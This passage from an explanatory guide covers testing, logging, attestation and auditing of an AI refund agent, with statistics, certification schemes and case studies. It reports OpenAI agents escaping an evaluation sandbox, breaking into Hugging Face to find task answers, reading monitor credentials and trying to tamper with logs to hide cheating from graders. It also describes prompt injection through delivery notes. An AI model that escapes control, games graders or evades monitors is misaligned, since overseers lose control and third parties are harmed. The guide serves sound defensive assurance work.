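Re-testing has the same problem. The retailer's 300-run test and NIST's vulnerability scan are different checks, though they look alike because both follow a change of model. A scanner can check every software library for known flaws without sending the agent a message, and the 300 runs would not reveal an unpatched library.

Crosswalks also go out of date. Colorado's original AI law let companies base an affirmative defence on NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so a crosswalk from 2025 could still list the defence. NIST's outline identifies attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition of its attack taxonomy. NIST released a draft successor to that edition in November, so the references may need revision before the first overlay is final.

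A crosswalk becomes much more reliable with a column for what each match leaves out. The retailer's entry for its order lookup test reads:

| Requirement | What the lookup test proves | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI: permissions on other systems | The agent can't open other customers' orders | The risk assessment, which is in the risk register |
| NIST outline: least privilege | The agent has limited access to order data | A list of the people and programs that can use the model |
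| California's audit rule: access controls | The agent can't disclose a stranger's order | Reviews of employees' access to the same data |

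## Testing the controls and recording what the system did

Each of the retailer's controls now has a pass criterion, and the testers have to check whether the control meets it. This is straightforward for the refund limits, which are ordinary code. Some fraud attempts succeed against the model, so the testers have to estimate how often that happens.

### Estimating how often an attack works

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Nine of the retailer's 300 test runs ended in a wrongful refund, so the measured rate is 3%. This is only an estimate of the true rate, which is what the testers would find if they could keep sending similar messages forever.

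Suppose the engineers rewrite the system prompt and the next 300 runs produce no wrongful refunds. The true rate is probably still above zero. If it is p, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1% that chance is about 5%, and for higher rates it is smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. When there are no successes at all, a shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

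upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

It would take 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%.

With a few successes, the testers can calculate a range on both sides of the measured rate. The last two rows below use Wilson's method, which works well for rare events. The last column applies each range to the 20 real attempts a month that the retailer's staff recognise.

| Wrongful refunds in 300 runs | Measured rate | 95% range | Successes a year |
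|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to 1% | Up to 2.4 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 2.2 to 10.3 |
| 9 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% | 3.8 to 13.4 |

If the true rate were 1%, the retailer would have a 91% chance of paying at least one fraudster in a year, despite its perfect test result. It can tolerate that risk when each fraud costs $200, but not if each one exposed every customer's records.

The ranges also matter when the supplier releases a new model. Suppose the old version paid nine wrongful refunds and the new one pays 15. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the retailer should run more tests before it decides which is safer.

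These figures are valid only if the runs are independent, but the 300 runs use only 60 wordings. If every wording either always worked or never did, the 300 runs would amount to 60 separate tests, and if none succeeded, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. The right upper bound is between 1% and 5%. Using 300 different wordings would narrow this range, though repeats help show how reliably a particular wording works.

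The assumption that real attackers resemble the test is more doubtful, because a fraudster can adapt each message to the agent's last reply. When researchers in 2025 and 2026 let attackers adapt to a particular defence, they often measured far higher attack success rates than the defence's developers had reported. Some defences that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set failed most of the time against adaptive attackers.

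The retailer therefore adds a second kind of test. Two testers who know how the agent works each get two days to try to get a refund they aren't owed, and they can change their wording after every reply. They report how long the first success took and how often their best wording works when they repeat it.

### What a test record must contain

A test result describes the model together with its instructions, tools and settings. OpenAI measured the effect of these conditions after its agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside its task could fall to less than 1% of the original level when it ran with a commercial product's system prompt and surrounding software instead of the lighter prompts that OpenAI's researchers use. Agents were also more likely to join in the misbehaviour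 when they had more room to reason. If a test record names only the model, readers could therefore misjudge how likely the customers' system is to misbehave by a factor of 100.

The retailer's test record contains:

- the date, the testers' names and whether they helped to build the agent
- the model's version name and settings, including how much reasoning the settings allow
- the system prompt, returns policy, tools and permissions, each with a hash
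- the exact messages, where they came from and how many times the testers sent each one
- the definition of success and the date on which someone wrote it down
- every reply and tool request, including those from runs that crashed or that the testers left out
- the result for each wording, and who or what judged it

Leaving out runs can change the result. If 40 of the 300 runs timed out and the testers ignored them, nine wrongful refunds would be 3.5% of the remaining 260 runs instead of 3% of all 300. The testers should also explain the timeouts, in case the hardest attacks caused them.

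The choice of grader matters because many companies use a second model to grade long transcripts. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. It observed some attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. The retailer avoids most of this problem by counting wrongful refunds from the refund service's log, which the agent cannot edit, and by having a person check each one against the returns policy.

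Testers should also find out what the agent does when it can't finish its task properly. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared information and ways around their restrictions. A refund agent is a much weaker system with a more routine job, but it too will sometimes face an impatient customer while the lookup tool is down, so the retailer adds 50 runs with the tool switched off.

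A record goes out of date when something it depends on changes. The retailer's two main tests depend on different things.

| Change | Test of the refund limits | Test of the agent's resistance |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, system prompt or returns policy | Still good evidence | Out of date |
| New tool or wider permission | Out of date if it opens another way to pay | Out of date |
| New code or settings in the refund service | Out of date | Out of date if the agent now gets different replies |
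| Update to LiteLLM or the chat program | Needs a short repeat | Out of date if the update changes the text that reaches the model |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | Still good evidence | Silent on that attack |

The retailer's control statements are stricter than this table because they require repeating the limits test after any change to the model. Repeating the test takes little effort, and the payments team doesn't have to argue about which changes call for a new test.

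### What to log, and who can change it

The retailer's tests cover attacks by testers it chose. To find out what happened with real customers, it needs logs detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct a single refund months later.

| Event | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The customer's login and message | Who asked, and in what words |
| The full text sent to the model, including the order record and delivery note | Whether someone hid instructions outside the chat |
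| The model's version name, reply and tool requests | What the agent tried to do |
| The refund service's decision and the rule it applied | Whether the control worked |
| An employee's approval or refusal | Who released a larger refund |
| Changes to prompts, tools, permissions and limits | Which rules applied at the time |
| Starts, stops and errors in the logging itself | Whether entries could be missing |

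Companies often forget the second row because they already store the conversation. If an attacker put instructions in a delivery note, the stored conversation would show an ordinary question followed by a refund with no apparent reason.

The agent also needs its own login for each tool. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one login to an internal server, by design. A log of a shared login shows that it was used, but not which agent used it.

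A log can also miss events. Khare, who develops a recording tool called AgentTrace, points out that each way of recording an agent covers a different part of its session. For example, a recorder placed between the agent and its tools captures only the requests that pass through it. If the retailer's engineers gave the agent a second, direct route to the card processor, the entries in the refund log would be accurate, but refunds sent by that route would be missing. The finance team can catch this by comparing the log with the card processor's monthly statement, since every payment should appear in both.

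The next problem is that the people who run the agent usually also run the log. The retailer moves its log to a separate cloud account, where the chat program and refund service can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The account's administrators work in finance rather than engineering, and neither the agent nor its tools hold a password for it. OpenAI's experience suggests that this separation is worthwhile, because its agents eventually read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

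The retailer also links the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so every Friday the retailer emails the latest hash to its corporate customer. If someone later rewrites the entries covered by that hash, the recalculated chain will conflict with the customer's copy. The chain cannot show whether the system failed to record an event in the first place.

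How long to keep these records depends on how late an investigation might start. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to the internal server on 20 April 2026, and the alert that led OpenAI to the full story came 90 days later, on 19 July. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have had no logs from before 19 June.

Keeping full logs can conflict with privacy law. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Six months of logs would contain about 240,000 messages, in which customers give their addresses, their illnesses and sometimes their card numbers. A full log is also a target for thieves, and its theft could lead to a lawsuit against the retailer, even though the log might help the retailer defend itself in a different case.

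The retailer removes card numbers before storage and keeps the full text for six months, which is also the minimum that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems. For disputed refunds and security incidents, it keeps the full text until the matter closes. It keeps the order number, amount, decision, rule and model version for five years. The hash chain covers a hash of each message rather than the message itself, so staff can delete the text without breaking the chain, and anyone can check a copy found later against the hash. The shorter entries still count as personal data, because an order number can be traced to a customer, so the retailer has to limit and log access to them too.

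Under this arrangement, if someone discovers in month eight that a certain phrase fools the agent, the retailer can no longer search its older conversations for that phrase, so it can list the refunds from that period but can't explain them.

### Why a written policy does not show that a control was in force

From January, the retailer's policy will limit the agent to the logged-in customer's orders, but the policy isn't evidence that the lookup service followed it on any particular day. The companies involved in the July incident have published enough about it to show how much a description can differ from the facts.

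OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. They exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their tasks.

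The description of the design was accurate, but OpenAI's later technical report shows that the isolation had failed weeks earlier. On 26 May, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and blocked the vulnerable routes.

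OpenAI believed that it had fixed the problem and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The logs would have supported that belief for a day and a half, with three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent got through. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw, so the repair may have closed every route it covered. OpenAI could have proved that those routes were closed, but not that the agents had no internet access.

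Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows what the victim could establish alone. The company used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data.

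Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The retailer would face a similar privacy question if it sent six months of customer conversations to an outside model for analysis.

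The two companies identified the source by comparing records and finding three independent matches, which are hard to explain as coincidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

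Other findings are weaker because they rest on an absence of evidence. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had planted a malicious file in Artifactory under a trusted name, and it "found no evidence" that any other workload had run the file. The strength of that finding depends on whether running the file would always have left a trace and whether the agents could have removed that trace. They had administrator rights over Artifactory again from 13 July, so Artifactory's own logs would be weak evidence by themselves. Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, but it described its software supply chain as "verified clean", which is a stronger claim because it means that somebody checked.

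OpenAI also stated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but this monitoring was not running at the time, and the people making the claim already knew what to look for. A control also depends on how staff respond to an alert. The alert on 27 June worked, but the evaluation continued. Evidence of monitoring therefore has to include what staff decided after each alert and why.

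The retailer's most useful precaution is to keep testing controls while they are in use. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check its controls, and the retailer can do the same with little effort. Once an hour, a test program uses the agent's credentials to request a $201 refund on a dummy order, and the refund service logs the refusal. After a year there should be 8,760 refusals, which is far better evidence than a policy and four quarterly tests. If someone switches off the limit for an afternoon, the log will show when, and any missing entry also needs to be explained.

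A probe tests only the route it takes. A probe that kept trying the blocked routes in OpenAI's server would still have passed after 8 July. The retailer's testers therefore look for new routes every quarter. The finance team's comparison with the card statement also covers payments made through routes nobody thought of.

### TRACE and hardware-backed records

The retailer's log is still reliable only if the retailer set it up honestly. The weekly hash proves that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. A new specification is meant to reduce this problem with hardware.

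The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it had taken over TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. The company OPAQUE contributed the specification, which it developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. TRACE defines a signed record of the software and policy an agent ran under and the tools it used. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that a processor isolates even from the machine's administrators. In a process called remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the software that starts there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

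Attestation involves three parties. The attester is the environment that runs the software and makes the claim. The verifier checks the processor's evidence and compares the measurement with the expected one. The relying party, such as a customer or an auditor, acts on the result. If the retailer adopted TRACE, the attester would be a protected program that runs on its rented server and checks the agent's tool requests. A separate company could act as verifier, and the corporate customer would be the relying party.

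In a single chat session, the processor would measure the program when it starts. The program would then load the refund policy, compute its hash, which changes if anyone edits the policy files, and add each tool request to a hash chain. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* describes an implementation in which the program produces the record for each session or call and signs all of it with a key that never leaves the protected environment. An append-only public registry holds an anchor for the record, which lets outsiders check that nobody replaced it later. The registry's operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove or edit old ones. The customer checks the signature and compares the policy hash in the record with the hash of the policy the retailer showed it.

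The main fields in *TRACE v0.1*, the first draft, each leave something open.

| Field | What it records | What the customer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Hash of the policy files, and whether the program enforced them | Whether the policy was a good one |
| Runtime | Type of processor, and the measurement taken at startup | Whether someone exploited the software later |
| Tool transcript | A hash and the number of calls | What the calls were, unless the retailer hands over the transcript |
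| Model | Supplier, name, version and a hash of the model's file | Whether a supplier that runs the model on its own computers really used that file |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whether the label was right |

The policy row is the most important. If the sales director had got the $5,000 refund cap, TRACE would have produced a valid record of the agent paying a fraudster $5,000 under an approved policy. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) notes that a record does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

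The runtime row reflects a gap in the technology as a whole. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* calls attestation at launch foundational but says that continuous attestation, which checks software while it runs, is "largely undefined". An attacker who takes over a program after it starts correctly may leave the launch measurement unchanged.

The hardware can fail too. The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes a similar design for checking agents' tool requests, warns that the design assumes a remote attacker or a dishonest administrator, not someone with physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems by placing a device that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such a key could forge the evidence. The retailer's customer would therefore still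 have to trust the cloud host's physical security, the chip maker and whoever wrote the measured software.

OPAQUE has used the Hugging Face incident to argue for TRACE. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, quotes OPAQUE's statement that documented policies and sandbox settings "do not, by themselves, prove which controls remained in force". The statement is correct, but it is less clear that TRACE would have changed much. The agents escaped through a flaw in a server they were allowed to use. A TRACE record could have confirmed that the approved network policy was loaded and enforced throughout, even while the agents were on the internet. Attested records of tool calls might have helped investigators work out which agent did what. However, TRACE does not record a model's reasoning, which OpenAI relied on heavily to understand why its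 agents behaved as they did.

OPAQUE also has a commercial interest. It sells confidential computing, the protected processing that TRACE requires, and AMD and Intel make the processors. Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI* quotes the head of TII describing the institute as "both an investor and a partner". These interests don't make the cryptography worse, and OPAQUE no longer controls the specification alone now that the Linux Foundation is involved. But a buyer should expect its backers to describe many problems as a lack of attested hardware. Download counts are usually weak evidence of demand, and so is the Linux Foundation's figure of nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks.

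TRACE is also at an early stage. Version 0.1 is a developer preview, and later versions may break software written for it. Related work, such as IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), is no further along. That draft format for auditable records of agents' conversations builds on the same attestation roles and the same kind of append-only registry as TRACE.

The retailer decides not to adopt TRACE for now. Its customer hasn't asked for it, and the retailer's failures would most likely come from a persuasive message or a careless change of settings, which the refund tests and hourly probes already address. A company that processes other firms' confidential data on rented machines has more reason to try it, because its clients worry about the people the hardware is meant to keep out.

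## Choosing an audit or certificate and reading the report

The retailer's test records, logs and hourly probes come from the retailer, so its corporate customer wants someone independent to examine them. Accountants, certifying bodies and a start-up that attacks AI agents offer to do this, but they examine different things.

### What auditors accept as evidence

An auditor needs "sufficient appropriate evidence" before signing an opinion. Control Institute's *Assurance Engagement* lists this among the five elements of an assurance engagement, along with suitable criteria to judge against and a written report. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, so one properly approved refund is not enough to show that thousands of others were properly approved. Appropriateness is its quality, meaning that it is both reliable and relevant. A tamper-proof log of refused refunds is reliable, but it is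 not relevant to whether the agent can open another customer's order.

Auditors gather evidence in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Method | How the auditor might check the $200 limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the head of payments how it works | The answer may describe how it ought to work |
| Observation | Watch a tester send a $201 request | It covers one moment, and people take more care in front of an auditor |
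| Inspection | Read the service's settings and its log of refusals | It depends on a complete and honest log |
| Re-performance | Send a $201 request, or recalculate past decisions from the original records | A new request covers only today |

Auditors do not accept inquiry alone as proof that a control operated throughout a period, but the rest of the ranking is a rule of thumb. Re-performance is the best evidence of what the refund service does today, but a year of logged refusals is better evidence of what it did last March. A careful auditor would use both, sending one over-limit request and checking that the log records it correctly. A correct entry is a reason to trust the older ones.

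Re-performance is less conclusive for a language model than for ordinary software. Suppose the auditor repeats the 300-run test that produced nine wrongful refunds and gets 13. This difference would mean somebody had made a mistake if the software were ordinary, but it is normal for a model. If the true rate is 3% and the runs are independent, about 96% of repeat tests will produce between 4 and 15 wrongful refunds. The auditor can still check that the wordings, settings and counting rules match the record, and can pool the two tests, which gives 22 wrongful refunds in 600 runs, or 3.7%.

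The rules on evidence may become stricter. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes the attestation standards and proposed revising them in early 2026. Its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, noted that demand for attestation was growing as companies report more on subjects such as cybersecurity. The drafts include stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment, but the AICPA had not issued a final standard by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

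### What a sample of 25 can miss

Each year the retailer's employees release about 3,600 refunds above $200, and each one needs a recorded approval. For a control that runs several times a day, auditors commonly check about 25 cases. If the control fails in a share p of cases, a random sample of 25 will contain no failures with probability (1 − p)^25.

| True failure rate | Unapproved refunds in a year | Chance that 25 cases show no failure |
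|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 7% |
| 5% | 180 | 28% |
| 2% | 72 | 60% |

A clean sample of 25 cases is therefore good evidence that the control doesn't fail 10% of the time, but poor evidence that it doesn't fail 2% of the time. The auditor would need about 130 cases to have the same chance of catching a 2% failure rate that 25 cases give of catching a 10% rate. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure could do, which ranges from the nuisance of an unapproved $210 refund to unapproved access to the customer database that could ruin the company.

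The arithmetic is also valid only for a random sample from a complete list. If the head of customer service picks the cases, or the list leaves out refunds paid by another route, the percentages are invalid. The auditor should compare the list with the card processor's statements and then draw the sample.

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need a sample. The refund log contains the amount and approval for every payment, so a short program could check all 3,600 and find every unapproved one. Auditors also commonly test a programmed control, such as the $200 limit, only once and then check that nobody changed the code without permission.

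### The main options

Besides SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, a company with an AI agent can choose AIUC-1, a standard for agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), or the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI scheme.

| Option | Subject | Examiner | Frequency | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 1 | Design of the controls on one date | Certified public accountant | Usually once, before a first type 2 | Report with the auditor's opinion |
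| SOC 2 type 2 | Design and operation of the controls over a period | Certified public accountant | Usually every year | Report with the opinion, tests and exceptions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | Accredited certifying body | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Certificate |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's behaviour under attack, and the controls around it | AIUC attacks the agent; an auditor that AIUC has accredited reviews the controls | Yearly audit, quarterly attacks | Certificate and audit report |
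| STAR for AI, level 1 | Answers to a questionnaire about AI controls | The company itself | Every year | Published questionnaire |
| STAR for AI, level 2 | The same answers, plus ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An automated scoring tool and a certifying body | Follows the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Entry in a public registry |

For a SOC 2 report, the accountant compares a company's controls with the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The report must cover security. It can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. A type 1 report is quicker because there is no observation period to wait for. But Mondaq notes that it covers only the design of controls, so it would not have shown that the retailer's payments team repeated its tests three weeks late in June.

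The current criteria contain nothing specific to AI. They cover access, changes and suppliers in general terms, and management writes the controls meant to meet them. A company can therefore have a clean report that covers its AI agent even if nobody examined prompt injection. A customer might also ask who did the audit, since KPMG lists the audit team's competence among the AI-related considerations for these reports.

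In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them early. A separate proposal in November covers how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Under the current criteria, points of focus help auditors exercise judgement, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one. If the AICPA keeps that rule, customers will still have to check which AI risks the auditor looked at.

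ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the certifying body reviews the documents and design of this management system in stage 1 of the audit, then checks in stage 2 whether the system works in practice. The retailer's auditor might ask who decides whether an agent can go live, and then look for that person's decision on the refund agent.

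A certificate is worth little if the certifier doesn't understand AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers, including how competent their auditors must be and how much time an audit should take. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow such rules. The US body, ANAB, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, so the earliest accredited certificates came before the new rules. A buyer should look the certifier up in the accreditation body's directory, because unaccredited firms can also issue certificates. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explored how government could support a high-quality market in AI assurance.

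At level 1 of STAR for AI, a company answers a questionnaire based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and publishes the answers. This is a self-assessment, but the standard format makes suppliers easier to compare. Level 2 adds ISO/IEC 42001 certification and an automated score for the answers. The scoring tool can flag vague answers but cannot check whether an answer is true.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants' institute

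AIUC-1 is the only one of these options in which the examiner attacks the agent. It has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists the risks it covers for customer-service agents, including prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and weak procedures for passing a customer to a human. This is close to what the retailer's corporate customer wants to know. (Fin sells a customer-service agent and holds the certificate.)

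*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help close them. They then attack the agent in production, trying to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sigman's employer, Schellman, was the first firm AIUC authorised to do these audits. BSI also does them (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November.

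AIUC revises the standard every quarter to keep up with research and incidents. This suits a field where attacks change quickly, but it means two agents certified in the same year may have met different requirements. A customer should therefore ask for the version of the standard as well as the date of the certificate.

AIUC began as an insurance venture. It announced a $15 million seed round in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) described its goal as building the insurance, audits and certification that companies would need before they adopted agents. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC argued that companies were hesitating because they didn't know which tools to trust or who would be accountable for failures. An insurer has good reason to write a safety standard because it must decide which risks to accept. Insurers also helped fund the start of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests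 electrical goods, in the 1890s.

The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused an insured loss. This incentive to be strict doesn't apply to agents that AIUC certifies without insuring, or to harms that the policy excludes. AIUC also tests safeguards that its own staff helped to improve, whereas California's audit rule disqualifies auditors who have made recommendations about the programme they examine.

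In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

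The combination makes sense because an accountant can check how a company runs its controls while AIUC checks how the agent behaves. AIUC's half is harder to accept as "independent", because partnering with accountants doesn't remove AIUC's interest in selling certificates and insurance. A buyer should also ask whether the accountant's opinion covers the results of AIUC's attacks or only the company's controls.

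### Certifying management or testing the agent

People who favour certifying management can point out that test results go out of date, while a well-run company will notice each change and repeat the test. One management system covers every AI system the company runs, and management also decides how much damage an attack can do. The retailer's two best protections were refusing to raise the refund cap to $5,000 and restricting the lookup tool. A test of the model's resistance to attack might have produced the same score with either cap.

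However, a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still release an agent that leaks data. Customers deal with the agent, not with the company's internal procedures. Chris Szymansky, the chief technology officer of the audit software company Fieldguide, argued that how agents behave on real data and under attack matters most. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. Szymansky was promoting a newly certified product, but his argument also applies to uncertified ones.

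Test results also need careful reading. In August, KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff about their expertise. The agent went through more than 900 tests, including tests for made-up facts, unsafe content and prompt injection. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

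Even if all 900 tests had been injection attempts and none had succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3 ÷ 900, or about 0.3%. At the retailer's 240 attempts a year, that would still allow nearly one success a year. The real bound for injection must be higher, because only some of the tests were injection attempts. Tahirkheli's description of the certificate as evidence of rigour, not immunity, is fair.

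Zeltser recommends looking for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. Sigman suggests that companies start with whichever they are better prepared for: ISO/IEC 42001 if their governance is mature, and AIUC-1 if their technical safeguards are. This order is easiest for the company and for an audit firm that sells both audits, but customers would learn more from an audit of the company's weaker area.

### How to read a report

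The retailer has to read reports as well as commission them. Its model supplier's SOC 2 type 2 report opens with the auditor's opinion. An unqualified opinion means the controls met the criteria in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor names something that didn't meet them. An adverse opinion means the failures were serious and widespread. The supplier received an unqualified opinion, and many readers would not read the rest of the report.

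The report covers the year to 31 March 2026, so in December it provides no evidence about the previous eight months. The supplier offers a "bridge letter", in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since March. The letter is useful, but it is management's own claim, much like an answer to an auditor's inquiry.

The retailer then compares the report's boundary with the service it uses. The auditor examined the supplier's American data centres, but messages from the retailer's European customers go to a data centre in Ireland. The retailer asks for a report that covers the Irish site too.

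The test results show that two of the 25 former employees the auditor sampled kept their access for more than a day after they left. That is 8% of the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. In a response printed next to the exception, the supplier says it has since automated the process. The auditor didn't test this claim, so the retailer asks for evidence of the automation, and asks whether either of the two people used their access after leaving.

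The supplier rents its computers from a cloud company, which the report excludes under the carve-out method. The report lists the controls the supplier expects from the cloud company, such as guarding its buildings, but the auditor did not test them. The retailer needs the cloud company's own report, or at least proof that the supplier reads it every year.

The list of complementary user entity controls comes last. These are the measures that the supplier leaves to its customers. One is to replace access keys regularly, which the retailer had not done since launch. The retailer's own SOC 2 report will contain a similar list for its corporate customer.

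A certificate contains less information than an audit report. For ISO/IEC 42001, buyers should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it adopted and explains why it left others out. For AIUC-1, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to submit. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

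A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. An executive at the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that the company prefers "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many cases. A familiar name such as SOC 2 doesn't guarantee careful work either. The company under audit chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, even without outright fabrication. The AICPA's podcast discussed the same promises in April (Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

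### Paradox.ai and the password 123456

Paradox.ai makes a chatbot that screens job applicants for many McDonald's restaurants. In February 2019 it announced that it had completed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 type 2 audits. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old test account by guessing its password, 123456, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The account exposed 64 million records, including applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

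The company described much less damage. It said the researchers briefly had access to the system that held all chat interactions, but not to job applications, and that they viewed and downloaded only five chats containing candidates' information. It also said that no data had leaked online and that nobody else had used the account. The two figures are compatible, because 64 million is the number of records that were accessible and five is the number of chats that were opened. But the reliability of the claim that nobody else got in depends on the quality of the company's login records since 2019.

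Paradox.ai admitted that it should have closed the account, which nobody had logged into since 2019 and which its yearly penetration tests had missed. When Krebs on Security asked how it had passed its audits, the company said that in 2019 it didn't hold its contractors to its internal security standards. It added that this has changed, and that it has updated its password requirements several times since.

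If the audits excluded contractors, the auditors could have described the company's own practices accurately without examining this account. Someone may also have created the account after the audit period, or the auditors may have relied on a sample. If the company had 1,000 accounts and only one had a very weak password, a random sample of 25 would include it 2.5% of the time. Sampling works well for finding common failures but is likely to miss a single disastrous one. A search for all accounts unused for 90 days would probably have found this one in minutes.

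Whatever happened in 2019, a customer who relied on those audits in 2025 had evidence about a period that had ended more than six years earlier. Paradox.ai has required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication since 2020, but that requirement wasn't applied to the account, and the researchers got in with a guessed password.

The retailer has a similar weakness because it still has no list of the logins held by the contractor who maintains its chat program. It decides to include the contractor in the audit's scope and have the auditor check every login instead of a sample.

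### The retailer's choice

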